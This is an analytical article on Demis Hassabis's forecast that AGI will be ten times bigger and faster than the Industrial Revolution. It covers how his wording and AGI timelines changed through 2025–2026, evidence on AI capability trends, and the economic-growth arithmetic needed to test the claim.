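# Demis Hassabis's forecast that AGI will be ten times the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster

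## What Hassabis said, and what the claim consists of

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, first as a start-up and later as part of Google. Since the summer of 2025, he has told interviewers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, will have about ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and happen about ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century.

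Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. His best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use it, according to *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hassabis won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work in 2024.

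He also has a stake in the subject. He made the statements discussed below as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, and he heads Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that applies AlphaFold to drug design. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a change of leadership on 5 August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the change followed model delays and a string of prominent departures. Hassabis is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu leads the laboratory, according to *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

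Definitions of AGI vary, and Hassabis's is demanding. His July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". In April 2026 he explained on 20VC, a venture-capital podcast (Versolexis hosts an unofficial transcript), that he uses the brain as the standard because it is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. In WIRED's *Demis Hassabis On The Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), he said that systems able to solve Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level could still get high-school maths wrong, and he took that unevenness to mean they were not yet general.

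The Industrial Revolution was the shift to machine production that began in Britain in the later 1700s, with textiles and steam power at its centre. It spread over roughly a century and eventually raised living standards enormously, though many workers lost their trades.

### How the wording changed

In early June 2025 Hassabis was already comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, but he did not quantify the comparison. SXSW London's *A Conversation on AI with One of Its Most Influential Figures* (2025) lists a half-hour session with him on 2 June. ClickZ's *Demis Hassabis on the Frontier of Intelligence* quotes him there as expecting "another industrial revolution", then adding "Maybe bigger." heise online's *Nobel Prize winner* reports that in the same session he compared AI with the electrification of the 1880s and said that people overrate AI now but underrate what it will have changed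 in about ten years.

The phrase "ten times" appears in neither ClickZ's nor heise online's report on Hassabis's appearance at SXSW London. Both reports are summaries, not transcripts, so they could have omitted a passing use, but at present there is no evidence that he used the phrase there. Readers could easily attribute it to the festival because PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* puts a photograph of him on the SXSW London stage beside words he spoke to the Guardian two months later.

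WIRED released its interview the next day. The interviewer, Steven Levy, was the first to bring up the Industrial Revolution, as a parallel for public anger about AI. Hassabis extended the parallel, saying AI would be "at least as big as the industrial revolution, probably a lot bigger".

The earliest known use of the number came seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman asks how worried programmers should be about their jobs. Hassabis answers that this disruption will be harder to handle than earlier ones because he expects ten times the impact in ten years instead of a hundred, which he multiplies to get "100X". A few minutes later, they discuss the mathematician John von Neumann, who, as Hassabis remembers it, expected computers to change the world even more than nuclear physics had. Hassabis agrees, and this time he gives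 ten as a minimum, saying "10 times at least".

Hassabis kept repeating the figure for a year. Crouse's *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (2025) quotes the Guardian interview of 4 August. StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025) is an unofficial transcript of Google DeepMind's podcast. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises a conversation with Bloomberg at Davos. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* covers the 20VC appearance, and McDowell (2026) presents the transcript of a talk at Stanford's business school.

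| Date | Occasion | On size | On speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | SXSW London | "Maybe bigger" | no figure | ClickZ |
| 3 June 2025 | WIRED | "probably a lot bigger" | no figure | WIRED |
| 23 July 2025 | Lex Fridman | "something like probably 10 times the impact" | "10 times faster as well" | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| 4 August 2025 | The Guardian | "going to be 10 times bigger" | "maybe 10 times faster" | Crouse |
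| 16 December 2025 | Google DeepMind podcast | "probably going to be 10 times bigger" | "it'll probably happen 10 times faster" | StationLM |
| 20 January 2026 | Bloomberg, Davos | "ten times bigger" | "ten times faster" | Stellar Moments |
| April 2026 | 20VC | "10 times the industrial revolution" | "at 10 times the speed" | The Decoder |
| 18 June 2026 (published) | Stanford | "10 times the impact", "probably an underestimate" | "10 times faster" | McDowell |
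| 14 July 2026 | His own essay | "perhaps 10x" | "at 10x the speed" | Hassabis |

Hassabis's hedging varies without any trend. In July 2025 he applied "probably" to the size. Two weeks later he stated the size as fact and applied "maybe" only to the speed, and in December he applied "probably" to both. The summary of his Davos remarks has no hedge, though its writer may have dropped one. In an undated CNBC interview, which Stellar Moments also summarises, "maybe" comes before the size.

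By the spring of 2026 Hassabis was qualifying the figure in a new way. On 20VC he said "I sometimes quantify" AGI like this, which makes the ten sound more like a habit of speech than a result. At Stanford he called it "probably an underestimate" but added that it was probably enough for people to try to comprehend and deal with, so he seems to choose the number partly for what an audience can absorb. In the essay, where he had time to weigh his words, he wrote "perhaps". These remarks fit a rough order of magnitude better than an estimate he has been refining.

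Hassabis's use of the comparison has changed more than the number has. In conversation he mostly uses it as a warning. On the Google DeepMind podcast, the host, Hannah Fry, asked what people could learn about disruption from the Industrial Revolution. Hassabis talked about displaced workers and the unions that people had to invent in response, and concluded that society would probably have to reduce the harm earlier this time. On 20VC he gave the figure after the host cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismisses fears of mass job loss. Hassabis granted that new technologies normally create new and better jobs, but thought this one would be bigger than any of its predecessors. At Stanford he complained that economists keep asking him where AI shows up in GDP, when they could be planning for something ten times the Industrial Revolution. But in the essay he follows the same figure directly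 with faster drug discovery, clean energy and new materials, so someone who has read only the essay will take it as a promise.

Others have made the comparison without giving multiples. On the day the essay appeared, more than 200 people, including 15 Nobel laureates and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly warned that AI's economic effects would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution and come much faster. The source is 金融界's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯称AGI影响为工业革命10倍，200余专家联名警告缓冲期仅几年* (2026), a machine-written brief on a Chinese financial news site, so it is weak evidence for the statement's exact wording. Such agreement lends some support to "larger and faster" but none to the figure of ten.

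### Four premises

The forecast bundles together four claims, and any one of them could turn out false while others hold.

1. AGI comes within years. In the essay Hassabis puts it "probably only a few short years away". Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported a range of two to three years and an "Einstein Test" that he has proposed for recognising it.
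2. Its effects are ten times as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Hassabis attaches no unit to the ten. Income per head, lives saved and jobs displaced would each give a different way of checking it, and probably a different answer.
3. Those effects take about a decade. It is not clear when the decade starts. He told WIRED that factories and robots would still have to obey physical laws after AGI arrived, so its effects on much of the real world might take "maybe another decade plus". In February 2026 Lichtenberg quoted him as expecting a new golden era of discovery in "10, 15 years' time". A decade counted from today and a decade counted from the arrival of AGI end several years apart.
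4. The outcome is abundance, if people share the gains. In the Guardian interview, as PC Gamer quotes it, Hassabis said that AGI should bring prosperity but that fair distribution was "more of a political question".

The forecast depends less on the first premise than it seems to. If AGI arrives on schedule but spreads slowly, because hospitals, regulators and building sites keep working at their old pace, Hassabis would be right about the date and perhaps eventually about the size, but wrong to expect the change within a decade. If the change is as large and as fast as he expects but a few companies keep most of the proceeds, the first three premises hold and the fourth fails. He acknowledged this possibility at Stanford, where he said that it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit, and that the world needed concrete answers now on how to spread the gains.

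AlphaFold is a specialised system, not AGI. At the same event, Hassabis said that, given a magic wand, he would have had researchers develop AGI more slowly, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, while specialised systems worked on disease. AGI might then have come ten years later, but society could have started benefiting before it arrived. If that is right, some of the impact in the second premise does not depend on AGI, and a late AGI would not by itself delay the forecast's benefits. It would also be hard to say how much of any future boom to credit to AGI.

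The opening sentence of Crouse's article attributes the tenfold change to "generative AI", the text and image models already on sale, but Hassabis had said only "it". PC Gamer's longer extracts show that he was talking about AGI, which he then thought was five to ten years away.

### The charge of hype

Jess Kinghorn, who wrote the PC Gamer piece, advised readers to be skeptical of the forecast because Hassabis, as chief executive of DeepMind, "obviously stands to gain a lot" from continued investment in AI. She grouped him with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also know the technology and profit when others believe in it. She argued that an outsider can hardly tell a sincere prediction from one that serves to keep investment coming. She conceded that Hassabis has demonstrable expertise and may well know what he is talking about.

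Hassabis has made much the same complaint about his competitors. Asked at Stanford why Americans view AI so negatively, he said that some of his peers, whom he did not name, were "way too certain" in their pronouncements when the truth was "huge uncertainty". He thought the public was probably picking up on slanted messages, and that some of these might be driven by ulterior motives, such as raising money.

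He has some grounds for distinguishing himself from the people he was describing. He told audiences at SXSW London and on 20VC that AI is overhyped in the short term, and at Davos he thought that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected job losses too soon. But he also claims that people badly underrate the next ten years, and this combined message is very convenient for a company that needs its investors to accept years of heavy spending. His caution has also varied. At Davos, according to Stellar Moments, he called Elon Musk's talk of the singularity "very premature". Within five months he closed a Google event by saying that people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity", by which he meant the new era that AGI will open.

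Hassabis has a stake in the forecast, so although it could still be right, his word is a poor reason to accept the number ten. He has not given a calculation for the number that anyone else could check.

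## When Hassabis expects AGI, and how that has changed

When Hassabis and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, they expected AGI to take about twenty years, or until around 2030. They based this on extrapolating the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and his co-founder Shane Legg wrote blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. Hassabis recalled this in the 20VC interview of April 2026, *Demis Hassabis: Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, when the host asked whether AGI now looked closer than it once had. "Not really," he said, and called the old estimate "pretty much on track".

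His public statements since then have varied more than that suggests. In May 2023, he said that AI with human-level intelligence could be "just a few years" away (Bove, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, 2023). By mid-2025, he put the chance of AGI in five to ten years at about 50%. He gave Axios the same range, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an undated summary that also mentions his high bar for AGI. He sometimes seems to have had the early end of the range in mind. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes his claim that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030".

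In 2026 the estimates became shorter and more frequent. Early in the year he said three to five years, according to Kanchwala, who notes that other outlets reported longer windows from Davos in January and an AI summit in India in February. In April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. At Stanford in May he said 2030, plus or minus a year (the automatic transcript McDowell presents has "20, 30"). By mid-July he had told Semafor two to five years, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In the latest known estimate, from an October profile in The Wall Street Journal's magazine, he said two to three years and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

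| When | What he said | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (with Legg) | about 20 years | around 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | 5 to 10 years, about 50% | 2030 to 2035 |
| Early 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within 5 years | by spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | 2 to 5 years | 2028 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

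In mid-2025, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, which meant about 2030 to 2035. In October 2026 he said two to three years, or about 2028 to 2029. The early end of his range is now about two years earlier and the late end about six years earlier, so most of the change is that he has stopped mentioning the slower scenarios. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because he gave even odds for the 2025 range and the reports of the October interview don't give any odds.

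Until the spring of 2026, Hassabis could reasonably say that the forecast of 2030 had held up since DeepMind's founding. The range he gave in October is the first of these to end before 2030, and its midpoint is about a year earlier than the date he gave at Stanford five months before.

### The abilities he called missing

These dates depend partly on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis thought in January that AGI was one or two breakthroughs away. On 20VC he described four weaknesses of current systems.

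- **Continual learning.** Developers train a model for months, and after that it learns little from use. The brain, as Hassabis described it, replays the day's memories, probably during sleep, and works some of them into what it already knows.
- **Memory.** Models rely on long context windows, meaning the amount of text they can take in at once. Users put everything into the window, which he called "a bit brute force".
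- **Long-term planning.** People can plan many years ahead, and he said current systems are not good at this.
- **Consistency.** He calls the systems "jagged intelligences" because they can do something remarkable when a question is put one way, then fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly.

It is hard to tell how much he thinks the date depends on solving these. In the same interview he gave perhaps a 50/50 chance that AGI still needed some breakthrough. If "very good chance" means 80%, he must think researchers are at least 60% likely to find any missing breakthrough in time, even if he considers AGI certain within five years when nothing is missing. That is high confidence, given that nobody can schedule discoveries. He also acknowledged that making models larger, on its own, brings smaller gains than it used to, though he called the returns "still very substantial".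 He disagrees with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers language models a dead end. In an interview on CMSWire, he said the only debate was whether they are "a key component or the only component" of AGI.

The best evidence of progress is on long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach one working year, or some 2,000 hours, after about six more doublings. That would be in the autumn of 2028, close to the start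 of Hassabis's latest range.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would shift the extrapolated date by only about four months. The bigger uncertainties are whether the trend will continue and whether a long horizon amounts to planning at all. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon would be enough to automate even coding, or whether any finite horizon would be.

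Consistency has improved less evenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but choosing a research direction is harder to train this way. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

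In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Hassabis had described AI's abilities to WIRED as uneven. The proof leaves no doubt about how capable models have become at their best, but it provides little evidence of how often they still fail at easy tasks.

Continual learning and memory are harder to assess. METR's horizons do not show whether models have them, because a model can finish a 27-hour task without keeping anything it learned for the next one. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) added that Hassabis expects AGI to differ from current models by reasoning consistently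 and producing original ideas. So he has brought the date forward while still regarding at least some of the gaps as open.

### The Einstein Test

Hassabis proposes testing a machine for originality by withholding a discovery and seeing whether the machine can make it. In Kanchwala's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and check whether it derived general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version that Hassabis reportedly proposed in February, in which a system with a 1901 cut-off would have to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. The 1911 version is probably harder, since several physicists were already close to special relativity by 1905.

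The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is relevant but does not count as a pass, because mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely, whereas Einstein had to work out which assumptions about space and time to give up. Hassabis made a similar distinction at Stanford about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It found strategies that professional players had never seen, and he counted them as novel but said there were higher levels of creativity.

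The test would be awkward to run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail only because it had too little training data. A single later document in that data could also reveal the answer. Almost every physicist in history would fail the test. That makes sense if the standard is the best that a human brain has done, but most people have a much lower bar in mind when they talk about human-level AI.

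### The "foothills of the singularity"

Hassabis uses "singularity" more loosely than writers on the future, who usually mean a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can foresee what comes next. At Stanford he said that AGI is the technology and the singularity is the period around its arrival, which he expects to be so different that it will effectively be "a new human era".

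Hassabis used "foothills" to mean that the climb had begun and most of it was still ahead. As evidence, he said that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using other software) had become "genuinely useful" in people's work that year, and that several technologies that he had expected later were coming together. He also chose the word for its effect, saying that society "needs to hear that" because there is not long to prepare.

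This is compatible with his reported "very premature" remark if in January he was denying that the singularity had arrived, and in May he was saying that it was on its way. He had already said at Davos, in a session the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, that the world after AGI would be "uncharted territory". At Stanford he still gave 2030, the same date as Legg, so his language became more dramatic some months before his forecast did.

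### Is there a date to forecast?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AGI will have a definite arrival date. In a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, published as *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (Cowen, 2026), he said he fully accepted that very powerful AI was coming but was not convinced that AGI was well defined. He saw "a continuum rather than a discrete point", and brought up the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship as its planks are replaced.

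Public use of the term "AGI" supports Hassabis. In October, 程 joked that a competitor's AGI had arrived the month before. If informed people can disagree about whether AGI is two years away or already here, its date depends heavily on the definition. That also makes it harder to say when the forecast's decade begins.

Hassabis's definition partly guards against this, because he has named abilities that a system must have and a test that it could plainly fail. He also dismisses the industry's standard benchmarks, which, according to 程, he thinks measure narrow improvements. But the abilities will probably not all arrive together, so a system might transform most office work and still fail the Einstein Test. Hassabis would then have to say that AGI was late, even though much of what he predicted about it was already happening.

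### Other forecasts

The objection that Hassabis has a stake also applies to his dates, because a near date helps AI companies raise money and recruit. His change of job in August 2026 did not remove that stake. Nolan reported that he told staff at the time that AGI was close and that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which treats the company's progress as one of the grounds for his shorter estimate. But success with a specialised drug-design system is weak evidence about when general intelligence will arrive.

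Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has a similar stake, predicted an even earlier date. Kanchwala cites his January 2025 prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. Amodei's standard is looser than Hassabis's, so the two may disagree less about the pace of AI progress than their dates suggest.

Regular estimates from forecasters outside the laboratories are a better check. One source is the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody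 deliberately slowed progress. The term refers roughly to the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

A superhuman AI researcher need not have every ability of the human brain, so it could exist a year or two before AGI in Hassabis's sense. The group's forecast therefore fits his estimate of 2028 or 2029, and AGI could arrive sooner if such a system sped up the remaining work. The forecast is also evidence against the idea that his stake explains the change in his estimate, because people without a laboratory to finance changed their estimates in the same direction over the same months.

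Their evidence was not entirely independent, though. Their November revision relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust, and Anthropic, which supplied the evidence, has an interest in how fast people think AI is moving.

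## What "ten times bigger" and "ten times faster" would mean

Hassabis gives no unit for "ten times", so anyone who wants to check the forecast has to choose one. Income per head, a country's yearly output divided by its population, is the obvious choice because economic historians have estimated it for Britain back to the Middle Ages. But the Industrial Revolution was surprisingly small by that measure.

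### How much Britain grew

Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, estimated that British income per head grew by 0.4% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.9% from 1830 to 1860, which compounds to about 68% over the century. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, reported slightly higher growth from a reconstruction he had made with four colleagues, at 0.44% a year from the 1750s to the 1800s and 0.74% over the next half-century. That compounds to about 80%, so income per head less than doubled on both estimates.

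The gap between them is small, and part of it comes from the choice of dates. Historians once disagreed much more. In 1962, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated considerably faster growth, which Crafts revised downwards in 1985 (to 0.35% a year for 1780 to 1801, according to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*). Estimates for the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, so slower growth implied that Britain was already fairly rich when industrialisation began.

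The pace was not new either. Income per head had grown by 0.82% a year in the late seventeenth century, but England's population was shrinking slightly at the time. The difference, according to Broadberry, was that incomes now kept rising while the population grew quickly, and the slumps that used to wipe out earlier gains became rarer and milder. Most of the rise in living standards that industry made possible came after 1860, so a total for 1760 to 1860 misses much of why the period mattered. If Hassabis is including that later rise, "ten times bigger" means far more than any of the figures below.

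### The arithmetic

If income per head doubles in a century, it grows by about 0.7% a year. Doubling in a decade, which is ten times faster but no bigger, takes growth of 7.2% a year. If the gain is also ten times bigger, income rises by 1,000% instead of 100%, to eleven times its starting level, which takes about 27% a year over the decade. But "ten times bigger" could also mean ten doublings instead of one. Income would then double every year, and people would end the decade 1,024 times as rich.

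| | A doubling | Crafts | Broadberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the century | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Yearly growth over the century | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Yearly growth for the same gain in a decade | 7.2% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Yearly growth for ten times the gain in a decade | 27% | 23% | 25% |
| Yearly growth for ten such gains in a row in a decade | 100% | 68% | 80% |

Hassabis's usual phrase, "ten times the impact", best fits the 23% to 27% row. The Decoder's headline about "ten industrial revolutions compressed into a single decade" sounds more like the bottom row. Few listeners would notice the difference, but on Crafts's figures people end up about eight times as rich in the first case and about 180 times as rich in the second.

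On the smaller reading, the forecast is bold almost entirely because of its speed. A rich country that grows by 2% a year, roughly the long-run American rate, multiplies its income about sevenfold in a century. Ten times the Industrial Revolution's gain would multiply it eight- or ninefold, which such a country would reach anyway in 105 to 110 years. China's output grew by roughly 10% a year in its fastest decades, when it could borrow technology that richer countries already had. The forecast requires more than twice that rate in countries that have no more advanced economies to copy.

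### Why "100X" is a rate

Hassabis gave Fridman the figure "100X" in July 2025 and explained it as "the impact and the speed combined". At Stanford, in the talk McDowell presents, he said "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" without the explanation. He is describing ten times the effect in a tenth of the time, which means a hundred times as much change in an average year. The total effect is still ten times as large, so reporting the forecast as a hundred times the impact would overstate it by a factor of ten.

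In the doubling example, people gain an average of 1% of their starting income each year for a century, compared with an average of 100% of it each year for a decade. That yearly gain is 100 times as large, but the compound growth rate is only about 39 times as high (27% compared with 0.7%) because each year's growth builds on the last.

### Other units and other calendars

Britain's population nearly tripled during the Industrial Revolution, so its total output grew about fivefold on either historian's figures. Ten times that gain in a decade would take growth of about 45% a year. The equivalent for productivity is 22% a year, since Crafts estimates that the output Britain got from a given amount of labour, capital and land rose by about 63% over the century. Productivity is arguably the fairer measure of a technology, because incomes also rose as people worked more days a year, which Broadberry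 notes they did as the eighteenth century went on.

Some changes cannot be ten times as large. Farming employed about 37% of British workers in 1759 and 24% in 1851, a fall of 13 percentage points, and ten times that would be more than the whole workforce. Life expectancy has more room to change. It rose by only a few years in England over the period, so a gain ten times as large would add decades to people's lives. Hassabis might care about this most, since he often talks about curing disease. Much of the gain could happen without a matching rise in income.

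The required growth depends on the dates as much as on the unit. Hassabis treats the Industrial Revolution as lasting a century, but Broadberry also gives growth for 1700 to 1870, when income per head rose by a factor of about 2.3. Ten times that gain at ten times the speed would take 17 years and require growth of about 17% a year. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Hassabis tied the change to "the advent of AGI", as Gairola (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis Predicts AGI Will Have 10x The Impact Of The Industrial Revolution*. That suggests the decade starts when AGI arrives. If the decade has already started, and growth stays normal until AGI arrives in 2029, an elevenfold rise would require about 40% a year for the remaining seven years. The choice of dates therefore changes the required growth much more than the historians' disagreements do.

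### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined growth at these rates in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He called growth explosive if world output rose by more than 30% a year. For most of history, he argued, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. If AI could do the work of people, including researchers, a richer society could build more AI whenever that was profitable, and the loop would start again.

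His argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every task and on research effort growing fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse similarly argued that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They pointed out that the research effort AI can supply is growing far faster than the number of human researchers.

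Their claim is the closest to Hassabis's, although they predict progress ten times as fast and don't claim it will be ten times as large. The difference is small, because a modern century contains about as much growth as ten times the Industrial Revolution. Fitting a century of 2% growth into a decade takes 22% growth a year. However, they mostly discuss technology, and discoveries don't raise incomes until people put them to use.

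*AI 2040*, a continuation of the *AI 2027* scenario, goes much further, with output growing by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The economics writer James Pethokoukis, in fasterplease's *FP! Week In Review #41*, called those numbers absurd, although he accepts that AGI could come soon. He thinks a public backlash is certain, and mentions that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs.

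That is a good reason to doubt that any democracy would let its economy double every year. It is a weaker reason to doubt 25% annual growth, because a country that held back its growth would fall behind others. Cowen expects protectionism to slow AI down but does not see how anyone could keep a more productive technology out of the market for long.

### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's economic effects would take decades even if the models improved quickly. Companies have to find uses for a model, build reliable products and reorganise work around them, and institutions have to adjust their rules. Their key assumption is that better AI does little to speed up those steps.

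Steam's slow effect on productivity supports them. According to Crafts, steam raised British labour productivity by only 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02% a year between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.41% a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Until about 1830, British industry got more of its power from water than from steam.

Some of the reasons for the delay do not apply to AI. Early engines burned too much coal, engineers did not understand the science well, and the price of steam power fell slowly. AI models improve within months, and a developer can release a new one to millions of customers on the same day. But Britain also had small markets, little investment in equipment and few educated workers, and better engines alone could not have fixed those problems.

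Cowen told Google DeepMind's staff that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity optimally. He expects AI to be quicker but certainly to take more than "a year or two", since "human bottlenecks are slow". A decade would be consistent with that, but he estimated 20 to 25 years for one social change, the decline of London's well-paid professional class.

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, also separates invention from use. In the fasterplease interview, he said that the AI frontier was accelerating "really, really fast", but that he had a lot of sympathy with economists' views on deployment. He said AI was already very helpful for writing code and was starting to be useful in law and call centres, but he thought companies would take much longer to restructure themselves around it. He recalled how long ago people had promised driverless taxis everywhere.

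People who expect explosive growth reply that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. It could write the software, retrain the staff and redesign the business, or start a new company without the old habits. This is a serious answer where adoption is slow because skilled labor is scarce, but it helps less where the delay comes from people who must give permission.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described a different obstacle, which would remain even if everybody adopted AI at once. When production needs many steps, those that are both essential and hard to improve limit overall production.

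If AI made half of all work free and left the other half unchanged, moving every worker and machine to the remaining half would at most double output. If AI made 90% of work free, output could rise at most tenfold, less than the elevenfold rise in the doubling example. To match that, AI would have to take over at least 91% of work, measured by cost, or make the rest much more efficient too.

Something like this happened in industrialising Britain. Textiles, metals and machine-making, where many of the famous inventions were made, still employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851, according to Crafts. In Broadberry's figures, industrial output grew by 3% a year after 1801, much faster than services. Yet between 1759 and 1841 industry's share of the economy by value rose only from 35% to 36%, while the share of services rose from 35% to nearly 42%. Industrial goods had become cheaper, so people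 spent a larger share of their money on things that machines had improved less.

The other side replies that AI would work on the last tenth too. Automated researchers could work on those steps, and robots could do the physical ones. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly machines can take over the tasks that are hardest to automate. Hassabis's definition of AGI does not settle this, because it covers what the brain can do, not whether there are enough robots, power stations or laboratories. People also choose to keep some weak links. Cowen expects them to keep demanding human trials for drugs even when they trust an AI's simulation.

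### Acemoglu's estimate, and the statement he signed

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%.

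Those inputs came from studies of models that people were using in 2023. The time horizons METR measures have lengthened greatly since then, so 4.6% is probably much too low. But even if AI took over every task in the economy, a 14% saving would raise productivity by only about 14%, far short of Hassabis's forecast. That forecast requires AI to make things radically cheaper or to invent new ones, and Acemoglu gave little weight to AI-driven scientific discovery within his ten-year period. Mallaby thinks Acemoglu is too pessimistic and complains that he does not use the tools himself, which is a much weaker objection than the age of his data.

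Acemoglu signed the July 2026 statement that compared AI's effects with the Industrial Revolution, although it sounds much closer to Hassabis's view. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement on 13 July, and two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Reuters counted 15 Nobel laureates among the first signatories, while the organisers counted 16. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026), as did Cowen and Paul Krugman.

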